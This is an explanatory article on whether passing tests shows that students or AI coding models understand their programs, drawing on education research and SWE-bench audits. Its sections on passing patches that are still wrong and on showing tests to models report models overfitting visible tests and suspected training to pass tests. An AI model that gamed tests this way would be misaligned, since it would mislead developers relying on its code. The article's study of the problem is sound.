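# Fragile knowledge and AI-written code: whether passing tests shows understanding, and what questions about a model's own programs reveal

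## What a passing test shows and what understanding a program means

In programming education, fragile knowledge means knowledge that is enough to produce a working program but is partial, hard to recall or misapplied, so that it fails when probed. Teachers apply the term to students who hand in working programs they cannot explain. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also produce working programs, so researchers have begun to ask whether the term fits these models too. They also ask whether questions about a program that a model has just written can reveal gaps that its tests miss. The answers depend a good deal on what a passing test shows and on what "understanding a program" means when the author is a machine.

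### How a language model writes code

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and, in code, symbols such as brackets and comparison signs. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A selection rule picks one, the system appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that in pretraining, developers adjust the model's numerical weights so that it predicts the next token over a very large body of text. They then fine-tune the same weights using examples of instructions with good responses and human preferences between responses, but they never write in a rule for what a loop does.

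Models for programming are often trained on more than this. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) points to training signals that come from running code, such as feedback from compilers and test suites. *CWM* (2025) describes a model trained partly on records of Python programs as they run, with the state of the variables at successive steps. A coding agent runs such a model in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, edit code, run the tests and revise. The agents that Silva and colleagues recorded took a median of 52 steps per run. When a system like this produces a passing program, it has often searched for one that passes, using a model that may already have been rewarded for passing tests during training.

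### One function and one small fault

A unit test runs a small piece of a program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the tester expects. A passing program gives the expected result on every test in a given set.

Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024), in *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, had GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI, write Python functions for short programming exercises. One exercise asked for the average of all positive elements in a list of integers. This is one of the model's solutions, with the function and two of its variables renamed:

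```
 1  def average_positive(numbers):
 2      total = 0
 3      count = 0
 4      for value in numbers:
 5          if value > 0:
 6              total += value
 7              count += 1
 8      if count > 0:
 9          return total / count
10      else:
11          return 0
```

The loop that starts on line 4 takes the numbers one at a time. If a number is greater than 0, line 6 adds it to a running sum and line 7 adds one to a count. After the loop, line 9 divides the sum by the count. If the list held no positive numbers, the function returns 0 instead.

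Tracing a program means working out step by step, without running it, what values its variables take and what it outputs. For the list [4, -2, 6], `total` starts at 0 and rises to 4. The -2 fails the condition on line 5, so lines 6 and 7 do not run. The 6 then raises `total` to 10. `count` goes from 0 to 1 to 2, so the function returns 10/2, which is 5. A unit test would call the function on this list and check that it returns 5.

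Changing "greater than 0" on line 5 to "at least 0" (`>=` in place of `>`) leaves the result on [4, -2, 6] at 5. On [4, 0, 6], however, the function returns 10/3 instead of 5, because the zero adds one to the count and nothing to the sum. A test exposes this fault only if its list contains both a zero and a positive number. Both versions give the same result on any list without a zero, and both return 0 on [0, 0] and [-3, 0].

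Such slips are common enough that testing tools deliberately insert them to check whether a set of tests detects them. PIT's *Basic Concepts*, the manual page of one such tool, uses the swap between `i >= 0` and `i > 0` as an example. Random testing gives only modest protection. Suppose a tester draws twenty lists of five integers between -100 and 100. About three times in five, none of the hundred numbers will be zero, and the faulty version will pass every test.

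### From passing to correct, and from correct to understood

A test set is a finite sample of the inputs a program might receive. The averaging function has infinitely many possible inputs, since Python puts no fixed limit on the size of an integer or the length of a list. Even if the inputs are restricted to lists of ten integers between -100 and 100, there are about 10²³ of them, and a machine that checked a million per second would need more than three billion years. This is why the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Dijkstra knew there were exceptions. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with a small enough set of inputs can be checked completely.

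So passing tests shows that a program is correct only under some further assumption. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues describe a possible one in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let *f* be the function that the task calls for, *P* the program and *D* a finite set of test inputs. The tester wants a *D* such that if *P* is not "pathological", and *P*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*, then *P* = *f*. A program is not pathological, in their sense, if its author was a competent programmer who understood the task well. Such an author may still get the program wrong, but it will be close to right, and well-chosen tests can rule out programs that are close but wrong.

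Given that condition, inferring that a program is correct because it passes its tests already relies on the author's understanding, so the pass cannot be independent proof of that understanding. There is usually other evidence that a human programmer understands, such as years of earlier work or a conversation about the design, but a model's understanding is what is in doubt. A pass is still some evidence of understanding, because an author with no idea of the task would rarely satisfy twenty varied tests by luck.

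Someone can write a correct program without understanding it. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) lists some of the ways students do this: they apply a template they only half understand, adjust an example until it happens to work, or copy. A model can do something like copying when it writes a function to average the positive numbers in a list, since this is a common exercise and similar solutions probably occur in its training data. A programmer who understands the function completely can also type `>=` instead of `>` by mistake, so an incorrect program doesn't prove that its author lacks understanding.

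### Questions about the author's own code

If tests cannot show whether a programmer understands their own program, one can ask them questions about it. Education researchers use the term "questions about learners' code" (QLCs) for questions that a computer generates from specific parts of a student's program and asks that student. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva proposed asking them right after the program passes its unit tests. The same procedure could be used with a language model that has written a program.

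To sort such questions, researchers use the Block Model, a grid that Carsten Schulte introduced in 2008 for teachers of programming. Its rows give the size of the part in question: an atom (a single element of the language), a block, a relation between blocks, or the whole program. Its columns separate the program's text, its execution and its purpose. Applied to the averaging function, the grid might look like this:

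| | Text | Execution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | Which names in the program are variables? | Which values does `total` take, in order, on [4, -2, 6]? | What is `count` for? |
| Block | Which is the last line inside the loop that starts on line 4? | How many times does the loop run on [4, -2, 6]? | What does the loop achieve? |
| Relation | On which line does the program create the `count` that appears on line 9? | Does line 9 or line 11 run on [-1, -2]? | Why does line 8 come before line 9? |
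| Whole | How many functions does the program define? | What does the function return on [4, 0, 6]? | What problem does the program solve? |

A computer can work out the right answer to most of these questions without a human marker. For the text question about the end of the loop, it parses the program into a tree, in which the loop is a node and the statements inside it are branches of that node. The last branch is on line 7, so the answer is 7. For an execution question, it runs the program and records the values of the variables. On [4, -2, 6], the values of `total` are 0, 4 and 10. QLCpy, the open-source tool behind the 2024 experiment, has eight question templates. It searches the program for the facts each template requires (a question about loops needs a loop), fills in line numbers and variable names, and adds wrong options to make a multiple-choice question. *CoRE* (2026), a test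 of code reasoning for AI models, similarly takes its correct answers from the recorded values of all the variables in a run, but language models write its questions and human experts check them.

It is harder to generate questions about a program's purpose. QLCpy has one template for this, a multiple-choice question about the best description of a given line. For line 8, the correct answer would be that it guards against division by zero; the other options are that it accepts new data, ends the program, or tells even and odd numbers apart. The tool can generate this question only where it recognises one of a few known patterns, and only 16 of the 399 questions that Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas generated from sixty programs were of this type. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (Obermüller and Fraser, 2025) presents thirty question types for Scratch, a language in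 which beginners snap coloured blocks together. All ten types about purpose call for a free-text answer, which a person has to mark. Automatic questions therefore cover what a program contains and does much more thoroughly than what it is for.

The state of the tools is only part of the reason. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, separates what code does, what it should do and what its author intended. Running the program shows only what it does. If line 5 contains the faulty `>=`, the answer key for [4, 0, 6] is 10/3, because the key is based on the program and not on the exercise. Someone who answers 5 has the correct average for the exercise but is wrong about what this program computes. This difference matters later because the main objection to questioning models is that they may answer by pattern matching, using the task description or resemblance to familiar programs.

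### Abilities and inner processes

The field remains "deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). One reason is that "understand" has at least two meanings.

In one sense, understanding a program is a set of abilities. The classic statement of this view is *Programming as Theory Building*, in which the computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmer's head and that the program text is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world matters it handles, justify each part of it, and respond well when it needs to change. Naur drew his evidence from experience with large systems. In one case, a team set out to extend another team's compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine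 can run), using the full annotated text and design notes. Several of its proposals would have wrecked the compiler's structure with needless patches. The original team saw this at once and offered simple alternatives. This is an anecdote about human teams, and an eleven-line function has little structure to damage, but it does show that people can have a working program and its documentation and still lack much of the understanding.

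Someone who understands the averaging function can predict its result on [4, 0, 6], explain why line 8 is there, change the function to average the negative numbers, and repair it after somebody has put `>=` on line 5. A behavioural test can directly measure whether a person or a model does each of these things.

Doing well on one test of program comprehension, such as tracing code, does not necessarily mean doing well on others. Wyrich defines comprehension as a "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", and reports that the few studies comparing common ways of measuring it in people overwhelmingly find that the measures do not correlate.

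The other sense of understanding, the process sense, concerns what happens inside the answerer. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A small Blockhead for the averaging function could store answers to every question about every list up to some length. It would answer all of those questions correctly without ever adding two numbers. It would therefore do well on the ability sense of understanding even though it understood nothing in the process sense.

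Actual models are not lookup tables, and we can infer little about how they work from the fact that they learned by predicting tokens, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They collect evidence of internal features that each represent one thing across many descriptions of it, and of compact circuits that replace memorised facts. They also find that cruder shortcuts persist alongside these. In their view, we should ask which mechanism a model uses for each task.

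A model's answers give only indirect evidence of how it produces them, by making some mechanisms less plausible than others. Researchers can get more direct evidence by looking inside the model, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact from the model's internal states. Silva and colleagues could read from the internal states of two coding models whether the current code passed its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a model can't necessarily use a fact that a probe can read. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short programs with single-digit answers. In the paper's main model, a probe could read the right answer on average 10.7 layers (successive stages of computation) before the model's own remaining layers could decode it, or about 38% of the model's depth.

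Probes have a copying problem too. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports using probes to read a variable's final value from four code models. Three of the four probes easily beat guessing from the whole vocabulary, but none clearly beat guessing from the values already in the prompt. The probes may therefore have picked up only what was in the prompt, not anything the model had worked out.

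## Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

Researchers can check whether a passing program is correct without settling what its author understands. They can run more tests or show the program to people who know the codebase. They have done this most thoroughly with patches (sets of changes to existing code) that coding agents wrote for the benchmark SWE-bench.

In SWE-bench, an agent gets a real issue report from one of twelve open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the developers resolved the issue, and has to write a patch. A grader then runs tests the agent has not seen. Some of them failed on the old code and should now pass, while others already passed and should still pass.

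Most published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers screened in 2024 for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI, which ran the screening, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In the Hacker News thread on that post, one of the benchmark's creators called it saturated, with a top score of 93.9%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation five months later (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026), after an audit found that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard is still useful here because it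 holds thousands of passing patches that anyone can test again.

### Testing the same patches harder

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 passing patches from the top thirty agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. They then used GPT-5 to write more tests for all 500 tasks. They first traced which lines of code affect, or depend on, the lines that the developers' fix had changed, and had the model write tests for any of those lines that no test yet ran. Next, they had it write deliberately wrong patches, each a variant of the developers' fix with a subtle fault that the original tests missed. Whenever a variant also passed the new tests, the model wrote another test to catch it.

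Of the 11,041 patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The failures were spread over 251 of the 500 tasks, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The first batch of new tests exposed bad patches in 190 tasks. Running the neglected lines raised that only to 198, and the deliberately wrong patches then raised it to 251. Tests that run every line can also miss the `>=` fault in the averaging function.

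In one task, Django, a web framework, had to give a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the developers' fix converts the password to a string. The original test used only the password `secret`, which is already a string. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion and passed the test, but they fail when the password is a number.

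Some of the 2,184 patches may not have been wrong. Yu and colleagues' summary of the Django issue does not mention numeric passwords, so the stricter standard comes partly from the developers' fix. When a model can see the fix while writing tests, those tests can also require some quirk of it. The researchers checked the tests for all 500 tasks, found such requirements in 53 tasks and corrected them. Without the new tests for those 53 tasks, 1,683 patches, or 15%, still fail. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, points out that 53 in 500 is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how many correct patches the stronger tests rejected.

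The SWE-bench grader runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so it can miss a patch that breaks something elsewhere. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), ran all the projects' available tests on 877 passing patches from three systems, and 68 failed, or about 8%. It also compared each patch with the developers' fix on newly generated inputs, and 260 patches behaved differently. People then inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51, a result that Wu and colleagues stress. So a sizeable minority of accepted patches are wrong, but for many others there is no agreed answer about what the program should do.

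Harder tasks do not have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-Bench Verified.

### What maintainers would accept

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project) from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the grader. The maintainers also saw 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had merged (taken into their main code) years before. They did not know which patches came from a person.

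The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgments are noisy, and METR scaled the models' results to allow for this. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' patches was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

That is a much larger share than Yu and colleagues found, partly because maintainers ask for more than correct behaviour. METR sorted the rejected patches into those that failed to fix the issue, those that broke other code, and those that were poorly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A patch in the last group may work perfectly. METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do, since each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, never saw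 a reviewer's comments.

The newest model in METR's sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Every model would have passed 60 to 80% of the tasks if judged on tests alone. Pass rates on a checklist written by experienced engineers were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, often because the model left old definitions and unused imports in the code. Some of these failures are only untidiness, but others are closer to what Naur saw in the compiler team whose additions worked against the program's structure, which in his terms does count against the author's understanding.

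### Letting the model see the tests

SWE-bench hides its tests, but a coding agent at work can often read the tests in the project. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, measured how seeing the tests affects results. They gave five fairly small models 148 hard Python tasks under five conditions, and sometimes told the models not to use the tests to write their code. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt, always judged on the full set of tests.

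| What the model saw | Qwen2.5-Coder | Phi-4 | OpenCoder | Ministral | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 24.3 | 23.6 | 17.6 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| All the tests | 50.7 | 54.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| All the tests, with the ban | 50.0 | 56.8 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 52.4 |
| About half the tests | 41.2 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 39.5 |
| About half the tests, with the ban | 40.5 | 39.9 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 37.8 |

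Every model's score at least doubled when all the tests were visible. The ban made almost no difference to that increase, but it did change how the code looked. With half the tests visible, Phi-4's programs differed from its description-only versions by an average of 39 added or removed lines. The ban reduced that average to 16 but hardly changed the pass rate.

The researchers also read the programs for more than thirty tasks. Most often, the models had used the tests to decide details that the description left open. One task asked for data from "a given URL or local file". All the models expected an ordinary file path until they were shown the tests, when they switched to accepting only addresses beginning with `file://`. In another task, the program had to raise an error when data was missing. OpenCoder got this right when it saw half the tests. When it saw all of them, it copied an empty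 dictionary from one test into its code as a default value, so the program never raised the error, and it failed.

The tests in this benchmark are often more exact than the descriptions, and a model that reads the tests learns what the task is, so not all of the rise in scores should be counted as cheating. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did not observe models exploiting weak test sets and did not test any frontier models.

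A program overfits the visible tests when it works on their inputs but fails on other inputs that the task covers. This can happen without anyone intending it. An author who keeps changing a program until the tests pass may stop at a version that passes by luck. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues review, models wrote patches for 449 tasks and checked them against machine-written tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed these tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's own hidden tests. After a round of revision guided by the visible tests, 251 passed, and 64 of those failed the hidden tests. Revision had added 22 passing patches but only 8 more correct ones. GPT-4o also gained 22 passing patches, of which 9 were correct. These are two older models in one set-up, and revision did help a little. In another experiment in the same review, human beginners also overfit.

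### What the author may have known

A wrong program can pass only if its tests are weak, and weak tests let it through whatever its author knew. In the case of the 25 Django patches, a model that left out the conversion may not have known that environment variables must be strings. It may have known this but failed to use it, or it may have decided that nobody uses a number as a password. The patch fails the stronger test in all three cases. The first two resemble fragile knowledge, but a considered decision does not. To tell the three apart, someone would have to ask the model what its patch does with the password 1234.

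Failures on an ambiguous task are weak evidence about the program's author. OpenAI had engineers review 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and reports serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name is not in the description, so a sound solution that uses another name fails. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found dependencies on unstated names or file locations in 25 of the 98 tasks of another benchmark. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one.

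On tasks like these, a pass deserves more suspicion than a failure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

A model can also misread a clear description and solve a similar problem instead, and its program passes if no test distinguishes the two. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of their rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. The incomplete fixes are the closest match in this research to the student who understands enough to handle ordinary inputs. The faulty logic is harder to interpret, since the model could have misread the issue or misunderstood the code. A model that has only misread the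 issue may know exactly what its own program does. It would then trace the program correctly, and only a question about the program's purpose would reveal the mistake.

Finally, a model may have the knowledge a task requires but write its code just to pass the tests. Yu and colleagues suspect that their agents had learned to do this, because training rewards models for passing tests. Their data cannot show it, because the agents could not see the grader's tests and could have fitted a patch to them only from memory, and because the study did not vary how the models had been trained. Ben Sghaier and colleagues offer clearer evidence. When Phi-4 was asked to produce a data file from the description alone, it wrote a program in four reusable parts. When it could also see the tests, it wrote the program as a single block, or nearly so. Both versions passed. Phi-4 was able to produce the better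 design, so its weaker program has little in common with fragile knowledge. A single finished program rarely shows whether a model lacked knowledge or was only trying to pass the tests, which is one reason Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, want evaluators to judge how an agent reached its patch as well as the result.

### Better tests and formal proof

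An engineer may reply that the tests are at fault and that better ones will solve these problems. Test sets are improving. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for the purpose. Nearly half include trial patches, some valid alternatives and others lazy or adversarial, which the grader has to sort correctly. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 67.3%.

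In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. For example, adding a zero to a list should never change the average of its positive numbers. Testing that rule would expose the `>=` fault on any list with a positive number in it. But running more tests takes time. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, larger test sets prevented some overfitting but left the repair system less time to try other patches, so it could end up with fewer correct fixes.

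A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers, not just a sample of them. A proof checker verifies each step. Dijkstra's complaint about testing therefore doesn't apply, and if the specification is right, a program whose proof passes the checker is correct. But somebody still has to write the right specification. A proof would not have helped with the 51 patches that reviewers could not judge, because nobody had settled what those programs should do.

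Proving a program correct still doesn't show that its author understands it. A proof relates a program to a specification, and it holds just as well if the author copied the program or arrived at it by trial and error. It is fair to presume that a mathematician who writes a proof by hand knows why the program works. An agent, however, can submit proofs until the checker accepts one, just as it can revise a program until the tests pass. An accepted proof is better evidence of understanding than a passing test, but the agent may still have produced it without knowing why the program works.

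Asking what a program outputs is less informative when the program does exactly what its description asks, because someone who never reads the code can predict the output from the description. A right answer shows that the answerer looked at the program only when the output differs from what the description implies, as it does with the faulty averaging function.

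## Students who cannot explain their own working programs

Teachers questioned novices about their programs long before software could generate the questions. For *Fragile Knowledge and Neglected Strategies in Novice Programmers* (1986), Perkins and Martin had instructors work with students one to one and ask questions such as what a particular element of a program does. The questions helped students move on, and the replies helped the instructor see what they knew. Students sometimes seemed not to know something they had learned, but could recall it after a hint, as Robins, Rountree and Rountree (2003) explain in *Learning and Teaching Programming*, a review of research on novices. Perkins and Martin called such knowledge fragile, a term that Gale and Sentance (2025) still use in *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python*.

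Perkins and Martin named several kinds of fragility, and the averaging function can illustrate each of them. Missing knowledge is knowledge the student has forgotten or never learned. A student who does not remember how to update a variable inside a loop cannot keep a running sum, and leading questions will not help. Inert knowledge is knowledge the student has but does not use. Suppose a student leaves out the check on line 8, so the function crashes on a list with no positive numbers. If an instructor asks what `total / count` gives when `count` is 0, the student may answer at once that dividing by zero is impossible, and add the check. Misplaced knowledge is used where it does not belong. A student who is used to showing results on the screen might end the function with `print` instead of `return`, so the number appears but the rest of the program never receives it. Conglomerated knowledge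 combines things that do not fit together, as in `for value in numbers if value > 0:`, which joins a loop to a condition in a way that Python does not allow.

Perkins and Martin studied why novices have difficulties, and thorough tests would reject all four of these attempts. But a correct line of code can come from equally shaky knowledge. When Gale and Sentance had 73 pupils aged 12 to 14 repair faulty Python programs, many fixed an error and then undid the fix without knowing it was right, perhaps because other errors kept the program from working. The logs do not record why pupils made changes, and the pupils had not written these programs themselves. *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) cites a closer case, in which a researcher followed two students for a semester. Both wrote original programs that gave the right results despite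 having a fundamental misconception.

### Three exercises on a web course

Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen looked for students like these in a whole class, an online introduction to programming in Finland. It was taught in English to working adults, some of whom had never programmed while others had done it for years. In the first of three exercises, students wrote a JavaScript function that joins a note's name to a number, so that "G" and 4 give "G4". In the second, they used one loop inside another to print the countdowns for three rocket launches. The third was a piano keyboard on a web page that records the notes a user plays. After submitting each program, students answered two or three questions about it in a line of free text, and any answer earned the same points.

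| Exercise | Question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Note function (82 students) | What are the names of the function's two parameters? | 95% |
| | Where do the parameter values come from on the test page? | 67% |
| | How does returning a value differ from printing it? | 72% |
| Rocket countdown (68 students) | What does the outer loop do? | 80% |
| | What does the inner loop do? | 75% |
| Piano (33 students) | Which parts run when the page opens? | 58% |
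| | Which parts run when the user clicks a note? | 79% |
| | How does the program remember the notes? | 91% |

Some of the mistakes were basic. When asked for the parameter names, one student answered "C and 3", which are values a caller might pass to the function. Several students thought the inner loop of the countdown prints "Lift off!", although that line is outside the loop.

The percentages include a few students whose programs had failed the tests. Among those with passing programs, 27 of 72 got at least one question wrong after the first exercise, and 20 of 66 did after the second. About half of the students who did the third exercise got at least one question wrong, but most of the class did not reach it or skipped it, so that figure comes from an unusual group.

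Eight of the 11 students whose programs failed could not say where the parameter values in the note function came from, compared with 19 of the 71 whose programs passed. The numbers are small, but as one would expect, they suggest that passing is some evidence of understanding, though many students who pass still cannot answer simple questions.

Lehtinen and colleagues then followed the students through the rest of the course. Those who had passed the tests on the first exercise and answered every question correctly earned a median of 98% of the exercise points in the next four chapters. For those who had passed but given at least one wrong answer, the median was 50%. In the last four rounds of the course, the median student in the second group also attempted fewer exercises, 33% compared with 75% in the first group. Both differences were statistically significant.

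After the countdown exercise, the same comparisons were 86% against 71% for points and 74% against 64% for exercises attempted. Gaps of that size would appear about half the time even if the two groups did not really differ. The researchers suspect that the questions about loops were too open-ended to separate students well. After the piano exercise, the students who had passed but answered wrongly attempted more exercises than any other group, though very few students were left by then.

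So the evidence for a link to later success comes from one exercise out of three, and even there, weak understanding may not be what held students back. Students who had taken programming courses before tended to answer the questions better (a correlation of 0.43). That experience would also have helped them with the later chapters, and the comparison did not control for it.

### The rainfall problem

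Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, used generated questions instead of handwritten ones and studied a more experienced class. The 291 engineering students had already completed a Python course. In the first week of the next one, in spring 2021, they solved the rainfall problem, a classic exercise that closely resembles the averaging function. The program reads daily rainfall figures until the user types -999. It ignores negative numbers and non-numeric input, and it returns the average of the rest, or 0 if there is nothing to average. Students could submit up to ten times, and all but 13 ended with a program that passed the four tests.

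QLCpy then generated two or three multiple-choice questions from each student's program, which the student could attempt once. In one question, students had to pick out the program's variable names from a list of words, and 86% ticked exactly the right ones. In another, they had to identify the purpose of a particular line, such as one that reads new input, and only ten got it wrong.

The remaining question concerned the part of the program that deals with input such as letters. In Python, a programmer puts code that might fail in a `try` block and puts the response to the failure in an `except` block:

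```
 5  try:
 6      amount = int(text)
 7  except ValueError:
 8      print("Not a number")
```

The question was from which line the program can jump to line 7. The answer is line 6, because the conversion to a number can fail there. Of the 243 students whose programs contained a `try` structure, 85% chose the right line. Nearly all the others chose the `try` line.

Altogether, 79 students (27%) missed at least one of these deliberately easy questions. Whether the miss went with poorer results on the course depended on the question:

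| Question | Wrong answers | Median course points, right answer | Median course points, wrong answer | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of variables | 42 | 5,272 | 5,603.5 | .556 |
| Jump to the `except` line | 36 | 5,366 | 4,227.5 | .011 |
| Purpose of a line | 10 | 5,348 | 3,941 | .006 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Since the researchers made three comparisons, they required a value below .017. The differences for the questions about execution and purpose met that standard, although the last row depends on only ten students. Students who missed the question about variable names did no worse on the course than the others, and their median was slightly higher.

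A missed question is not always a sign of fragile knowledge. Eleven students failed to tick a name that they had used for a list or in a `for` loop. A student could use `i` correctly in a loop and know what values it takes without thinking of it as a variable. Other students ticked `print` or `return`, which is more worrying in a second course, but some of these may also be slips, because students had to make a separate decision about every word.

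In the published counts, 79 students gave 88 wrong answers, so at least 70 of these students missed only one question. If missing one question had made a student no more likely to miss another, about 80 students would have missed at least one, which is close to the actual 79. Three questions are too few to say much about any individual, but the counts don't support the idea that a distinct quarter of the class did not understand its own programs. They fit better with small gaps in different places, or with ordinary slips.

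### Questions that require tracing

Students do much worse on questions that require tracing, which the rainfall questions did not. *Automated Questionnaires About Students' JavaScript Programs* (Lehtinen, Haaranen and Leinonen, 2023) describes a trial in which Santos and colleagues tested a question generator for Java with volunteers from an introductory course. The volunteers answered about 75% of the questions correctly overall. They scored above 80% on questions about the program's text but below 50% on questions about its execution, such as the values a variable takes, yet they felt fairly confident about both kinds. Success on the same type of question also varied a good deal from one program to another.

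Lehtinen, Haaranen and Leinonen built a similar tool for JavaScript and tried it on an online course, where 51 students agreed to take part. The small exercises asked students to halve a number, count down from 5 to 0, count how often a word occurs in a list, and repeat a note. Once a program had passed its tests, the student saw questions about it with five possible answers each. Success rates ranged from 97% down to 33%, and were highest for questions about the program's text and lowest for questions that required tracing, such as choosing the sequence of values that the program assigns to a variable. Guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, so 33% is a poor rate for a program the student has just finished.

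Students do much worse when they have to keep track of values as they change, but questions about execution are not always harder for them than questions about the program's text. On the web course, more students could describe what their loops did than could say where the parameter values came from, even though the parameter question was meant to be about the text. The rainfall class did as well on the jump to the `except` line, a question about execution, as on variable names.

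Tracing questions seem useful for finding gaps in understanding, since a student can often answer a question about a program's text by pointing at a word. But tracing is tedious. According to Robins and colleagues, students may fail to trace a program even when they know how, so a wrong answer may reflect habit as much as a lack of knowledge. Researchers also disagree about how closely the ability to read code is tied to the ability to write it. A 1996 review quoted by Robins and colleagues found very little correspondence between the two, but later studies cited by Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen found that students who trace well also tend to write similar code well.

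Several wrong answers from the same student are more informative than one. In the JavaScript trial, students who kept answering wrongly also had more trouble writing their programs and were likely to drop out. They tended to tinker, making one small change after another until the program worked. A student could plausibly get a program to pass this way with little understanding of it. However, the trial was small, and the researchers present it as a pilot.

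### An oral examination of 247 students

These students all wrote their programs before AI models could easily do it for them. When a course allows AI help, a working program is even weaker evidence that the student understands it. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports on one such course, an introduction to operating systems at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Its 247 students could use AI assistants for their programming exercises, but they then had to take an exam on the code they had submitted.

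An AI system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 conducted the examinations, which the researchers call oral although the students typed their answers. In each examination, the system asked three questions in 16 minutes, with the clock stopped while it prepared the next question. It had the student's code, quoted specific lines, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. An answer that explained what the code does and why earned a 5, one that explained only what it does earned a 3, and one that contradicted the code earned a 1. The next question was harder after a score of 4 or more and easier after a score of 2.5 or less.

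One student had written a C program that responds to signals, which are short notices that the operating system sends to a running program. The function for handling a signal was empty, and the program did its printing elsewhere. The examiner asked why the student had not printed the message inside that function. The student gave sensible practical reasons but missed the main one, which is that printing from inside a signal handler is unsafe, and the answer earned a 3. The student answered later questions better, including a hard one about the order of the output, and finished with 91 out of 100. QLCpy could not have generated the first question, because it concerns a design decision.

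Two more AI graders, running on the same model, then scored the oral examination and the quality of the code. The first read the examination transcript without direct access to the code, and the second read the code without seeing the examination.

The first two exercises also had automatic tests, which hardly distinguished between students. The median test score was 100 on both exercises. Among the students who took the oral examination on the second exercise, 99.4% scored 90 or more on the tests, while oral scores ranged from 15 to 93.

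That spread is useful only if the oral score measures understanding. No human examiner marked the same students, so Sarne and colleagues checked this indirectly, using an approach the psychologists Campbell and Fiske set out in 1959. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same or a related quality, and discriminant validity if it agrees little with measures of something different. A new eyesight test, for instance, should rank people much as an optician's chart does and should not rank them by height.

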